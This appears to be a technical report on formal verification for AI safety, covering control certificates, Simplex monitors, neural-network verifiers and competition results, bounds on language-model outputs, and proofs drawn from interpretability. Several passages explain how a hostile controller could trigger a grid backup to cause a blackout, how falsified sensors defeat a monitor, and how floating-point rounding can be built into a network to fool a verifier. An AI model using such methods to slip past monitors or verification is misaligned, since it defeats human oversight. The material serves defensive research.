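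In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) turned this into a certificate that, with probability at least *p*, a system reaches a target without entering an unsafe region. The function *V* must never be negative, and it must be at most 1 in every starting state and at least 1/(1 − *p*) in every unsafe state. Until the system reaches the target or *V* exceeds 1/(1 − *p*), the expected value of *V* must fall by some fixed amount at each step. For *p* = 0.99, *V* would have to grow a hundredfold before the system could become unsafe, and the chance of that is at most 1 per cent. The method can't certify a probability of exactly 1 when there is an unsafe region, since 1/(1 − *p*) would be infinite.

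This certificate requires the probability distribution of the disturbances as well as the equations. It covers gusts drawn at random from that distribution, but not disturbances that an attacker chooses, each to do the most damage.

The proven probability of success can be low. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, had an agent cross a square of nine rooms without touching the walls while random noise disturbed its movements. The agent's state had only two variables. A single network trained for the whole trip sometimes hit a wall, and the checker could not verify it. The team then trained a separate network for each leg of the trip, with a limit of four hours per leg. The legs that passed had proven success rates of 57.7 to 75.1 per cent. The best complete route had three legs, and its proven success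 rate was only 33.0 per cent because the rates for each leg multiply.

These figures are lower bounds, and none of the plotted runs along this route touched a wall. Even so, a proof that a reactor stays safe at least a third of the time would be worthless. Proving 99.9 per cent safety over three legs with equal bounds would require about 99.97 per cent on each. The same paper makes this somewhat easier by using the limit on how far a system can move in one step. In its example, this lowers the bound on failure from 1 per cent to about 0.13 per cent without changing how high *V* must be in unsafe states.

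### Joining certificates together

A national power grid has thousands of variables, and checkers slow down as variables are added. Engineers would therefore like to certify small parts separately and combine the results. The difficulty is that each part disturbs its neighbours. Suppose that *V*₁ and *V*₂ measure how far two linked power networks are from normal operation, and that

d*V*₁/d*t* ≤ −*V*₁ + 0.4·*V*₂ and d*V*₂/d*t* ≤ −*V*₂ + 0.4·*V*₁.

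Each disturbance dies away on its own but feeds into the other network. Adding the two lines shows that *V*₁ + *V*₂ falls at a rate of at least 0.6 times its size, so the pair settles down. If the coupling were 1.2 instead of 0.4, the sum could grow and the proof would fail, even though each network is stable alone.

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give a general rule for certifying systems built from connected parts. Each part has a certificate that assumes a limit on its inputs and guarantees a limit on its outputs. The guarantees of connected parts must imply one another's assumptions, and the coupling must leave "enough slack", meaning that it may use up only part of the rate at which disturbances die away. The paper is purely theoretical and leaves the extension to supermartingales for later work. *Safety of layered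 control systems via control barrier morphisms* (2026) proves a related theorem for combining two certificates of different properties, such as a barrier function and a Lyapunov function, into one that covers both.

These results make larger proofs conceivable, but nobody has yet used them to certify a system on the scale of a grid. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, says that realistic systems with learned parts still cannot be completely verified, and recommends Simplex to protect them while they run.

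### Which severe risks does this cover?

These methods suit properties of physical state, such as the voltages on a grid, but do not protect against deception or harmful advice. Ammann's British programme aims to apply them to energy, water treatment and medical devices. Ammann envisages systems in which one certificate covers a main controller, a monitor and a backup together. If the proof accounts for every command the main controller can send, it holds even if that controller is hostile, as with a containment layer.

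The monitor relies on measurements of the machine's state. If its distance sensor may be wrong by up to 2 metres, the backup can take over at 52 metres instead of 50. But if the monitor uses a neural network to detect obstacles and the network misses one, a larger margin won't help. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses this problem by extending the architecture to perception, where the learned and safety components work together. An attacker who can falsify the sensor readings could also cause a failure without tampering with the controller.

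The equations must also hold as conditions change, including in rare states that a hostile controller might steer the machine into. They are more likely to hold for a single power transformer than for a grid, whose behaviour depends partly on how customers and neighbouring operators respond to events.

Finally, the backup must be able to bring the system to a safe state. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down. A grid can often protect its equipment only by disconnecting customers, which may be the harm that people fear. A hostile controller could then cause a blackout without breaking any proven limit, by pushing the grid towards the edge of the safe set until the monitor switches to the backup.

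## What can be proved about a neural network directly?

Monitors and backups keep a machine safe whatever its learned controller does, but they can be disruptive. On a power grid, for example, the backup may have to disconnect customers. A proof about the network itself could rule out some bad commands in advance, so the backup would be needed less often. Such a proof is possible in principle because the weights stay fixed after training, so each output can be calculated from the input by known arithmetic. It is difficult because there are far too many inputs to try, and a large network does a great deal of arithmetic.

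### The verification query

Let *f* be the network, *X* a set of inputs and *S* a set of safe outputs. The verification query is whether *f*(*x*) lies in *S* for every *x* in *X*. A verifier either proves that it does, finds a counterexample (an input in *X* whose output is outside *S*) or runs out of time.

The value of a proof depends on *X*, which for local robustness is a small neighbourhood of one example. A 32-by-32-pixel photograph of a stop sign, with three colour values per pixel, has 3,072 brightness values. *X* might contain every image made by changing each value by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. The query is whether "stop sign" gets the highest score for all of these images. A proof covers about 10²¹⁴⁷ of them, but they are all versions of one photograph. If a verifier succeeds on 66 per cent of 10,000 test photographs, that figure is only an estimate for new photographs,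 so it is a distributional guarantee.

A global property covers every input, or a whole region defined without pointing to examples. Global properties work when each input has a physical meaning, such as a speed between 0 and 300 metres a second. Nobody can write a formula for "all images of stop signs", so most proofs about image networks are local.

### Bounds on a small network

Many networks are built from one simple function, ReLU(*z*), which equals *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tiny network has one input *x* between −1 and 1 and computes

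*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

The task is to prove that *y* ≤ 1.5. The simplest method is to pass intervals through the network. ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*) each lie between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak, because the intervals don't capture that both terms depend on the same *x* and so can't both be large.

Linear relaxation keeps track of *x* by replacing each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the line (*z* + 1)/2, which joins the two ends of its graph. Therefore

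*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 + (−*x* + 1)/2 = 1,

which proves the property. Another way is to split on the sign of *x*. If *x* is at least 0, the second term is 0 and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is at most 0, the first term is 0 and *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1.

Bounding each ReLU with straight lines can fail to prove a true property. For example, the function *d* = ReLU(*x*) − ½·ReLU(2*x*) is 0 for every *x*, so *d* ≤ 0.25 is true. For *x* between −1 and 1, the line (*x* + 1)/2 lies on or above ReLU(*x*), and the line 2*sx* lies on or below ReLU(2*x*) for any *s* between 0 and 1, so *d* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 − *sx*. Setting *s* = 0 gives *d* ≤ 1, and the best choice, *s* = ½, gives *d* ≤ 0.5, so no choice of *s* proves *d* ≤ 0.25. Considering negative and non-negative *x* separately does prove it, because the bound is exactly 0 in each case.

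Branch-and-bound combines these methods. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole input set. If they are inconclusive, it divides the inputs or fixes the sign of one ReLU's input, then computes bounds for each part. It continues until it has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample. Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits needed, and each further split can double the work.

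The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes shapes that trade speed for precision, from intervals to zonotopes and polyhedra. All of them can include outputs the network never produces, so a verifier that uses them can be sound but may fail to prove a true property.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

The classic test case is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of collisions. It has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers describing the unmanned aircraft and another aircraft and scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. One property to verify is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. This is a global property because it covers a whole region of positions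 and speeds.

Each ReLU's input can be positive or negative, so 300 ReLUs allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Earlier solvers split each ReLU into two cases, which made the search grow exponentially (*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, 2018). The solver introduced in *Reluplex* (2017) postpones these splits, so it could verify networks about ten times larger than earlier solvers could.

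*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes how the solver does this. The solver temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be wrong for its input, repairs these errors as it goes, and splits into cases only when it has to. In the small network above, a counterexample would need *a* + *b* > 1.5, where *a* and *b* are the outputs of the two ReLUs. The solver might start with *x* = 0, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.6, which gives the required sum, but both outputs are wrong for *x* = 0. If repairs keep failing, it splits on the sign of *x*. When *x* is positive, *b* must be 0, so *a* would have to exceed 1.5, but *a* can't exceed 1. The negative case fails in the same way, so no counterexample exists.

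*DeepSafe* (2017) describes Reluplex as sound and complete, where "complete" means that it always reaches an answer given enough time. The original ACAS Xu checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The standard set now has 186 queries, and three tools decided all of them in the 2026 round of an annual competition for verifiers, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. Each counterexample gives engineers a specific situation in which a network breaks a rule.

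### What verifiers can do in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports how 13 tools performed when the organisers ran them on hardware of equal cost. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of them (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It adjusts the slopes of its lines to tighten the bounds, as with *s* above, and combines this with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It also decided all 245 queries in a smaller second track.

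The runner-up, Vibecheck, decided 3,108 queries. Two people built it in two months with Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, decided 46 per cent of the queries.

The table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

| What the networks do | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
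| Certify the safety of controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Plan power generation on a grid | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Classify sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Classify images into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classify images with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Read traffic signs with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
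| Classify large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Proofs are hardest when many of the network's inputs can vary enough that many ReLU inputs could take either sign. The VGG16 queries range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and when the change is small, most ReLU inputs can take only one sign. Another benchmark has image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and the winner decided 20 of its 21 queries.

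A year earlier, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 16 main-track benchmarks. α,β-CROWN also won that year, deciding 2,575 queries. The increase to 3,164 does not measure progress, because the organisers changed the set of benchmarks. In both years, linear bounds with branch-and-bound outperformed every other approach.

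Verifiers also make mistakes. In the main track in 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave 1,135 wrong answers between them. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58, α,β-CROWN one and Vibecheck none.

These counts combine false proofs with invalid counterexamples, though only a false proof would lead anyone to trust an unsafe network. They may also miss some false proofs, because the right answer to most queries is unknown and a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Some benchmarks therefore use problems with known answers. One turns logic puzzles with known solutions into networks, and another, SoundnessBench, hides counterexamples where standard searches are unlikely to find them. The winner's one wrong answer was on SoundnessBench. Ladner and colleagues'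 longer-term goal is for every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check, so that nobody needs to trust the verifier.

### Why depth and attention loosen the bounds

Language models are transformers, a type of network with many layers that each combine information from different parts of the input. The 2026 competition included a benchmark of two small transformers for images, with two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The designers kept them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component, layer normalisation, with a simpler one. The task was to determine whether a network's answer stays the same when each brightness value changes by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. α,β-CROWN proved that it does in 123 of 200 cases, with a limit of 100 seconds per case. This understates its success on ordinary images, because the designers had removed images that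 a basic method could verify easily.

A tool called ACT reported all 200 as proved. That may be correct, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The designers of this benchmark also warn that it may fail to expose unsound verifiers, because they removed nearly all images with known counterexamples. The safer figure is therefore 123.

Bounds can loosen with depth even when the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that each layer takes two numbers *a* and *b* and returns (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2. Two such layers give back the original *a* and *b*, but interval bounds widen by a factor of √2 at every layer, so after 20 layers they are about a thousand times too wide. Linear relaxation is exact here because the layers are linear, but it loses precision at every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. If the input lies between −*r* and *r*, the upper line is *r*/2 too high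 at zero. Wider ranges therefore cause larger errors, which widen the ranges in the next layer.

Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information, adds another difficulty. It takes a weighted average of several values, with weights that depend on the input. Suppose it averages two values between 4 and 5, using weights between 0.2 and 0.8 that add up to 1. The result must lie between 4 and 5, but a verifier that bounds each weight separately can only conclude that it lies between 0.2·4 + 0.2·4 = 1.6 and 0.8·5 + 0.8·5 = 8. Verifiers can use better relaxations than this, but the weights come from exponentials of products of uncertain quantities, which straight lines approximate badly.

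Current language models are much larger than these networks. Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta released in December 2024, has 80 layers and 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as VGG16 and more than 900,000 times as many as the larger of the two competition transformers. Leading companies generally don't publish the sizes of their newest models, but few people expect them to be smaller.

### What has been proved about language models

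*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless obtains sound results for Llama-3.3-70B by fixing a single prompt and bounding the probability that the model's response breaks a rule. Because there is only one input, the verifier can run the model on it and doesn't need intervals or lines. The difficulty is instead the number of possible responses.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token (word or word fragment) in turn. BEAVER builds a tree of partial responses and always extends the most likely unresolved one. A program called the oracle classifies each complete response as acceptable or unacceptable.

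Suppose BEAVER has found two complete responses, an acceptable one with probability 0.63 and a violation with probability 0.15. The remaining 0.22 belongs to responses it has not finished exploring. The probability of an acceptable response is then at least 0.63, and at most 0.85 if all the unexplored responses are acceptable. These bounds are valid no matter when the search stops. Wadhwa and colleagues also proved that no other order of extending partial responses resolves everything above a given probability in fewer runs of the model.

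The evaluation of BEAVER covered five openly available models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks: leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. A prompt counted as risky if the probability of an acceptable response was provably below 90 per cent, and safe if it was provably 90 per cent or more. For Llama-3.3-70B on toxic text, BEAVER certified 279 prompts as risky and one as safe, leaving 20 undecided. A sound verifier based on random sampling certified only 34 as risky. Across all five models, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts on this task as sampling did, with less than a quarter of the computation. On insecure code, it certified only 1.2 times as many.

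The team chose prompts to provoke bad behaviour, so these results don't describe ordinary use, but they show that a proof can be a good way to establish danger. In another test, two models reasoned in writing before answering. For 22 per cent of one model's reasoning texts and 49 per cent of the other's, the drafted code passed the security check, yet the final answer had more than a 10 per cent chance of failing it, a risk that someone who read only the reasoning would have missed.

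The method is much weaker as a guarantee of safety. "Safe" here still allows a violation in one response out of ten. Responses were also at most 16 or 32 tokens long, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. With five equally likely choices at each of 32 steps, there would be about 2 × 10²² responses. To show that the probability of a violation is below one in a million, BEAVER would have to resolve all but a millionth of the total probability. On the toxicity task, an average of about 21 per cent was still unresolved for Llama-3.3-70B when the search ended.

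The bounds also apply to one prompt at a time. Wadhwa and colleagues extend them by drawing prompts at random from a fixed collection, which gives a statistical result for that collection but not for other prompts an attacker might use. For example, with 95 per cent confidence, each of the five models had more than a 10 per cent chance of leaking an address on at least 42 per cent of the adversarial prompts in the collection.

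Finally, the proof also depends on the oracle. For toxic text, the oracle was another neural network, so the proof concerns what that network labels toxic. The trusted base also includes the exact weights and the sampling method, since the bounds hold only for sampling directly from the model's own probabilities.

According to Wadhwa and colleagues, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) derive a lower bound on the probability of harmful content. Such a bound can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. Most other certificates for language models use random sampling and give statistical guarantees.

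### Training networks to be easier to verify

Much of the difficulty comes from loose bounds, so developers can train a network to keep the bounds tight. In interval-bound training, a program computes intervals that contain the network's possible outputs for inputs near each training example, then adjusts the weights to make even the worst output in those intervals acceptable. This favours functions that intervals can bound tightly over others that may be more accurate.

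Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained with a recent method of this kind. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved local robustness within 1,000 seconds. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

| Images | Allowed change in brightness (of 255) | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
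|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary training gives well over 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, so protection against changes of 2 lowers accuracy by at least several percentage points, and protection against changes of 8 lowers it by more than 30. Some of this loss comes from robustness itself rather than from verification, because a network that must ignore larger changes has less information to use.

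The verifier can limit a network's certified accuracy. The wide network is more accurate than the standard one but has a lower certified accuracy, because the verifier timed out more than twice as often. If every image that timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6 per cent and the standard one 72.6 per cent. The wide network may therefore be the more robust of the two, but the verifier could not prove this in the time allowed.

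*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes results showing that, in theory, neural networks can approximate any continuous function and still be verifiable with interval analysis. But the construction probably requires a network of exponential size. Even a loss of accuracy like that seen on CIFAR-10 would be hard for a language model developer to accept while competitors avoid it.

### When the running network differs from the verified one

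Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. A 32-bit number near 100 million can only be a multiple of 8, so adding 1 to 100 million leaves it unchanged. Someone who wants to fool a verifier can exploit this. Let *x* be an input between 0 and 1, and let part of a network compute

*h* = *x* − ((*x* + 10⁸) − 10⁸).

In exact arithmetic, *h* is always 0, so a verifier could prove that adding 1,000·*h* to the output changes nothing. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, *x* + 10⁸ rounds to 10⁸, so the bracket becomes 0 and *h* equals *x*. The running network can therefore increase its output by as much as 1,000 despite the proof. An attacker can build this using only ReLUs and weighted sums.

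Smaller differences arise without an attacker. Kaulen and colleagues found in 2025 that the same counterexample could violate a specification on one machine and satisfy it on another, because different hardware rounds differently. When they accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by up to one millionth, the number of wrong answers rose from 62 to 495. Most came from SobolBox, a tool that searches by sampling and whose developer says its claims of proof are unsound. But three other tools went from few or no wrong answers to between 17 and 20 each.

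Such a tolerance can also make two contradictory answers look right, if one tool proves the original property and another finds a counterexample to the relaxed one. In 2026 the organisers therefore required inputs to satisfy the specification exactly and reran every counterexample on fixed software. If the output came within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool got its points, but the result did not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on details of how the computer runs the network.

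A verifier can protect against rounding by widening its bounds to include every result that the hardware might produce. PyRAT's developers say their tool, which came third in 2026, does this on ordinary processors. A verifier can prove less with wider bounds, and the bounds must cover the number format and order of operations that the deployed system uses. Protecting against rounding can also slow the verifier, and even *Reluplex* relied on floating-point arithmetic for speed. Rounding is likely to be a bigger problem for language models, because companies often run them with 16 or fewer bits per number and change the software frequently.

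### Which severe risks fit the query?

A query needs a set of inputs and a set of safe outputs, both defined mathematically. Unsafe grid commands fit this requirement best. In the competition's power-grid benchmark, a network predicts how to run generators for a given demand. The queries test whether power balance, line loads, generator output and voltages stay within tolerance when demand varies around a known case. The winner proved that they do in 62 of the 69 queries and found counterexamples in six. These properties are still local, and the benchmark's designers say that the variations in demand do not exactly match physical laws. The benchmark for controller certificates is closer to a global guarantee because its properties cover every state in a bounded region, but its systems have only two to six state variables.

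For harms that depend on the meaning of text, verification has to represent meaning as numbers. The sentence benchmark does this for small classifiers that could screen messages to a chatbot, for example by recognising medical questions. A language model turns each sentence and its paraphrases into points with 30 coordinates. The verifier then checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing those points. The winner found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes, but some may not correspond to any sentence. For the other 418 boxes, a new paraphrase can still fall outside the box. The language model that produces the coordinates is also part of the trusted base.

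If a specification is easy to write, ordinary software can often enforce it without a proof about the network. Suppose a DNA-screening network must flag every sequence that differs in at most ten letters from a listed 200-letter pathogen sequence. A short program can do this by comparing the letters and counting the differences. Proving that program correct is far easier than proving that the network flags all such sequences, which number more than 10²¹, too many to test. A verified containment layer can likewise cap payments or outgoing traffic whatever the network does. A proof about the network is most useful where blocking an output would itself do damage, as when the network controls a power grid.

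Some properties of language models can be stated exactly but are far beyond what current verifiers can prove. One example is that no prompt of up to 1,000 tokens makes the model output a particular command. A proof would rule out any hidden trigger for that command within that length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ such prompts, and a verifier would need bounds that stay tight through dozens of attention layers. Even with a proof, the model could output a different command with the same effect. Nobody can write down the set of honest outputs, so researchers cannot state the absence of deception as a query unless they first connect deception to something measurable inside the network.

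Wadhwa and colleagues think proofs are especially needed for models whose weights are public, because an attacker can remove any filter around such a model. A proof about the weights doesn't depend on a filter, but the attacker can also retrain the model, and the proof does not apply to the new weights.

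## Does understanding a network's mechanism make proofs possible?

Bound propagation follows a network's arithmetic step by step without using any knowledge of what the arithmetic is for. Such knowledge can make a proof much shorter. For example, once we know that the small network ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) computes the absolute value of *x*, we can immediately conclude that its output never exceeds 1 for inputs between −1 and 1. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for facts like this in trained networks. They study a network's weights and activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) to work out what procedure it has learned. They have used the results to shorten proofs about one-layer networks that do simple mathematical tasks. Proofs exist about single layers of language models, but not yet about a whole model.

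### Heads, circuits and features

A transformer layer has two main parts, a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each head scores the tokens available to it and uses the scores to copy a weighted average of information from them to the current position. The MLP applies weighted sums and a function such as ReLU to each position separately. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that reproduces some behaviour of the whole.

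Attention weights are fairly easy to interpret because they show which tokens a head draws on. MLPs are harder because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network as a stand-in. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point in the model from a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. A transcoder uses such features to compute the MLP's output from its input. Another language model then summarises the texts that activate each feature to give it a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". The labels are informative about the original model only if the stand-in is faithful, meaning it computes nearly the same thing.

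### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced the idea of turning such explanations into proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting points, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer, with one attention head and no MLP. The 64⁴ possible inputs (about 16.8 million) are few enough to try them all, and the models got 99.92 per cent right on average.

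The head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the input is 12, 7, 50, 49, the 50 gets about three-quarters of the weight and the 49 nearly all the rest, so 50 receives the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and just 2,401 inputs contain no number larger than 6.

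Each proof strategy consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program reads a model's weights and outputs a number. The argument shows that this number can't exceed the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A record of the program running on a particular model completes the proof, so the proof's length depends on how many operations the program performs. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 strategies and ran them on all 151 models. The table gives average results for some of them.

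| Strategy | Accuracy proved | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ (about 2 million) |
| Sub-cubic with simplified attention scores | 67.5% | 2²² (about 4 million) |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging step | 34.9% | 2²¹ (about 2 million) |

The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. It requires no understanding of how the model works, but each extra number in the input multiplies the number of cases by 64.

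The cubic proof uses the fact that the head takes a weighted average, so a mixture of numbers can't do more damage than the worst of them alone. To cover 12, 7, 50, 49, the program checks simpler inputs with the same largest number and the same last number, such as 12, 12, 50, 49 and 7, 7, 50, 49. If the model gets all the simpler inputs right, it must get the original right too. The program therefore considers only three different numbers at a time, which gives at most 64³ combinations, or about 262,000. It also computes shared parts of the arithmetic only once, and in total it needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force. The proved accuracy is 4.6 percentage points lower than with brute force, because the program assumes the least favourable order and counts an input as wrong if the model fails on any of the simpler ones.

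A language model may have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which would give 10¹⁵ combinations of three. Sub-cubic proofs consider only two numbers at a time and need the full explanation of how the model works. Since the attention head gives very little weight to numbers well below the largest, the program can treat them as one group and assume that the head copies whichever one would distort the output most.

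Considering two numbers at a time ignores how parts of the calculation vary together. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two terms that both depend on the same number *y*. The terms are 5 and 0 when *y* is small, and 0 and 5 when *y* is large, so the lead is always 5. A program that minimises each term separately gets 0 + 0 = 0. If it first works out the second term's average for each value of *y* and moves that average into the first term, it gets 5. This averaging step raises the accuracy that the sub-cubic proof can establish from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

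Other strategies replace the table of attention scores with its single largest component, which is about 600 times the size of the next. The bounds tended to be tighter for models where this component was more dominant, which suggests that a more faithful explanation gives a better proof of the same length. These strategies saved no operations on models this small and would do so only with larger models and vocabularies.

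### Why small errors lead to weak bounds

No explanation of a trained network accounts for every weight exactly. Subtracting the main pattern from a matrix of weights leaves small numbers with no visible pattern, which Gross and colleagues call noise. A proof must cover this noise too, and if nobody knows how it combines across the network, the proof must assume that it combines in the worst possible way.

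The attention scores in these models come from multiplying four matrices. Suppose each matrix is 32 by 32 and every entry has an error of size ε with a random sign. Each entry in the product of the four error matrices is then a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms of size ε⁴. Because the signs are random, most of the terms cancel, and the sum is typically about √32,768 · ε⁴, or 181ε⁴. A proof that uses only the size of the errors must allow for 32,768ε⁴, which is 181 times as much.

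When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately in the experiment, their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting accuracy bound useless. Multiplying out the full matrices would reveal the actual error, but a short proof is supposed to avoid that computation. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why the noise cancels. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens, but such a proof would no longer be a deterministic guarantee.

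### Adding numbers and combining rearrangements

The models that pick the largest number have no MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that do have one. These networks add numbers modulo 59, keeping only the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. They represent numbers as points on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and add them by rotation. Earlier researchers had discovered this but treated the MLP as a black box.

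Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. If 2*s* is the angle for the sum of the two inputs and *t* is the angle for a candidate answer, the integral is

∫ ReLU(cos(*s* + φ)) · cos(*t* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(2*s* − *t*),

taken from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when the candidate is the correct sum. Each neuron's weights determine its own value of φ, and the network's 512 neurons cover the circle fairly evenly. They work in groups, each with its own frequency, which is the number of times that counting from 0 to 59 goes round the circle.

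Trying every input showed that the network's sums differ from the exact integral by 3 to 5 per cent, depending on the frequency. The proved bounds on this error were 48 to 70 per cent, more than ten times too large, mainly because the proof adds up the errors of all the rectangles, although neighbouring errors partly cancel. Any bound below 100 per cent shows that the explanation is at least partly right, and the proof takes much less work than trying every input. But the proof covers only one step of the calculation and doesn't bound how often the network gives the right answer.

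Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, obtained accuracy bounds for networks with a hidden ReLU layer. Their main example was a network that combines two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so the network has 14,400 possible input pairs. Two earlier teams had explained such networks in different ways.

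Wu and colleagues' program takes an explanation of how a network works and builds an idealised network that follows that explanation exactly. It then calculates the right answer's lead over the other answers in the idealised network, and how much smaller that lead could be in the real one. If the lead is 5 and could shrink by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer. Because the idealised network treats all inputs symmetrically, a single run gives its lead on every input.

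On 100 trained networks, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It proved at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of them and proved nothing for about half. The team examined the failures and found that many of these networks did not work the way the explanation described. One of the earlier explanations gave a bound of zero for all 100 networks.

The bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong. But a wrong explanation produces an idealised network that differs greatly from the real one, so the program proves little or nothing. An explanation can therefore come from an untrusted source, including an AI system, just as a certificate for a controller can.

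A tight bound is also better evidence for an explanation than the usual experiments, in which researchers alter part of a network and see whether its output changes as predicted. The results of such experiments had seemed to fit the earlier explanation, but they also seemed to fit it when Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on a network that could not work that way. A loose bound is weaker evidence against an explanation, because the looseness may come from a crude step in the proof.

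### Proving that a circuit matches the network

Proofs can also test explanations of a network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows this with circuits in image networks. Researchers usually check a circuit on sample inputs, but a circuit that passes may stop matching the full network when an input changes slightly. Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that the two outputs differ by at most δ for every input in a region around each example. Their algorithm starts with the whole network and tries removing each component in turn, leaving it out only if the proof still succeeds.

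They compared this with a version of the algorithm that checks only samples. All the certified circuits match the network throughout the region by construction. The table shows how many of the circuits from the sampling version also match.

| Images | Sampled circuits that matched throughout | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
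| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The certified circuits are only slightly larger, so adding a few components was enough to make the match hold throughout the region. But finding them took thousands of times longer, on networks that are tiny compared with language models.

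To run a circuit alone, a researcher must also choose values for the components outside it, usually zero or their average. The circuit may match the network with those values but not with others that the components take in normal operation. Hadad and colleagues took circuits found with zeros or averages and tested them against every value the other components could take in a region. Between 33 and 63 per cent still matched the network, depending on the dataset and the method. Their verifier can also certify a circuit against all these values, though this took an hour and a half per circuit on CIFAR-10.

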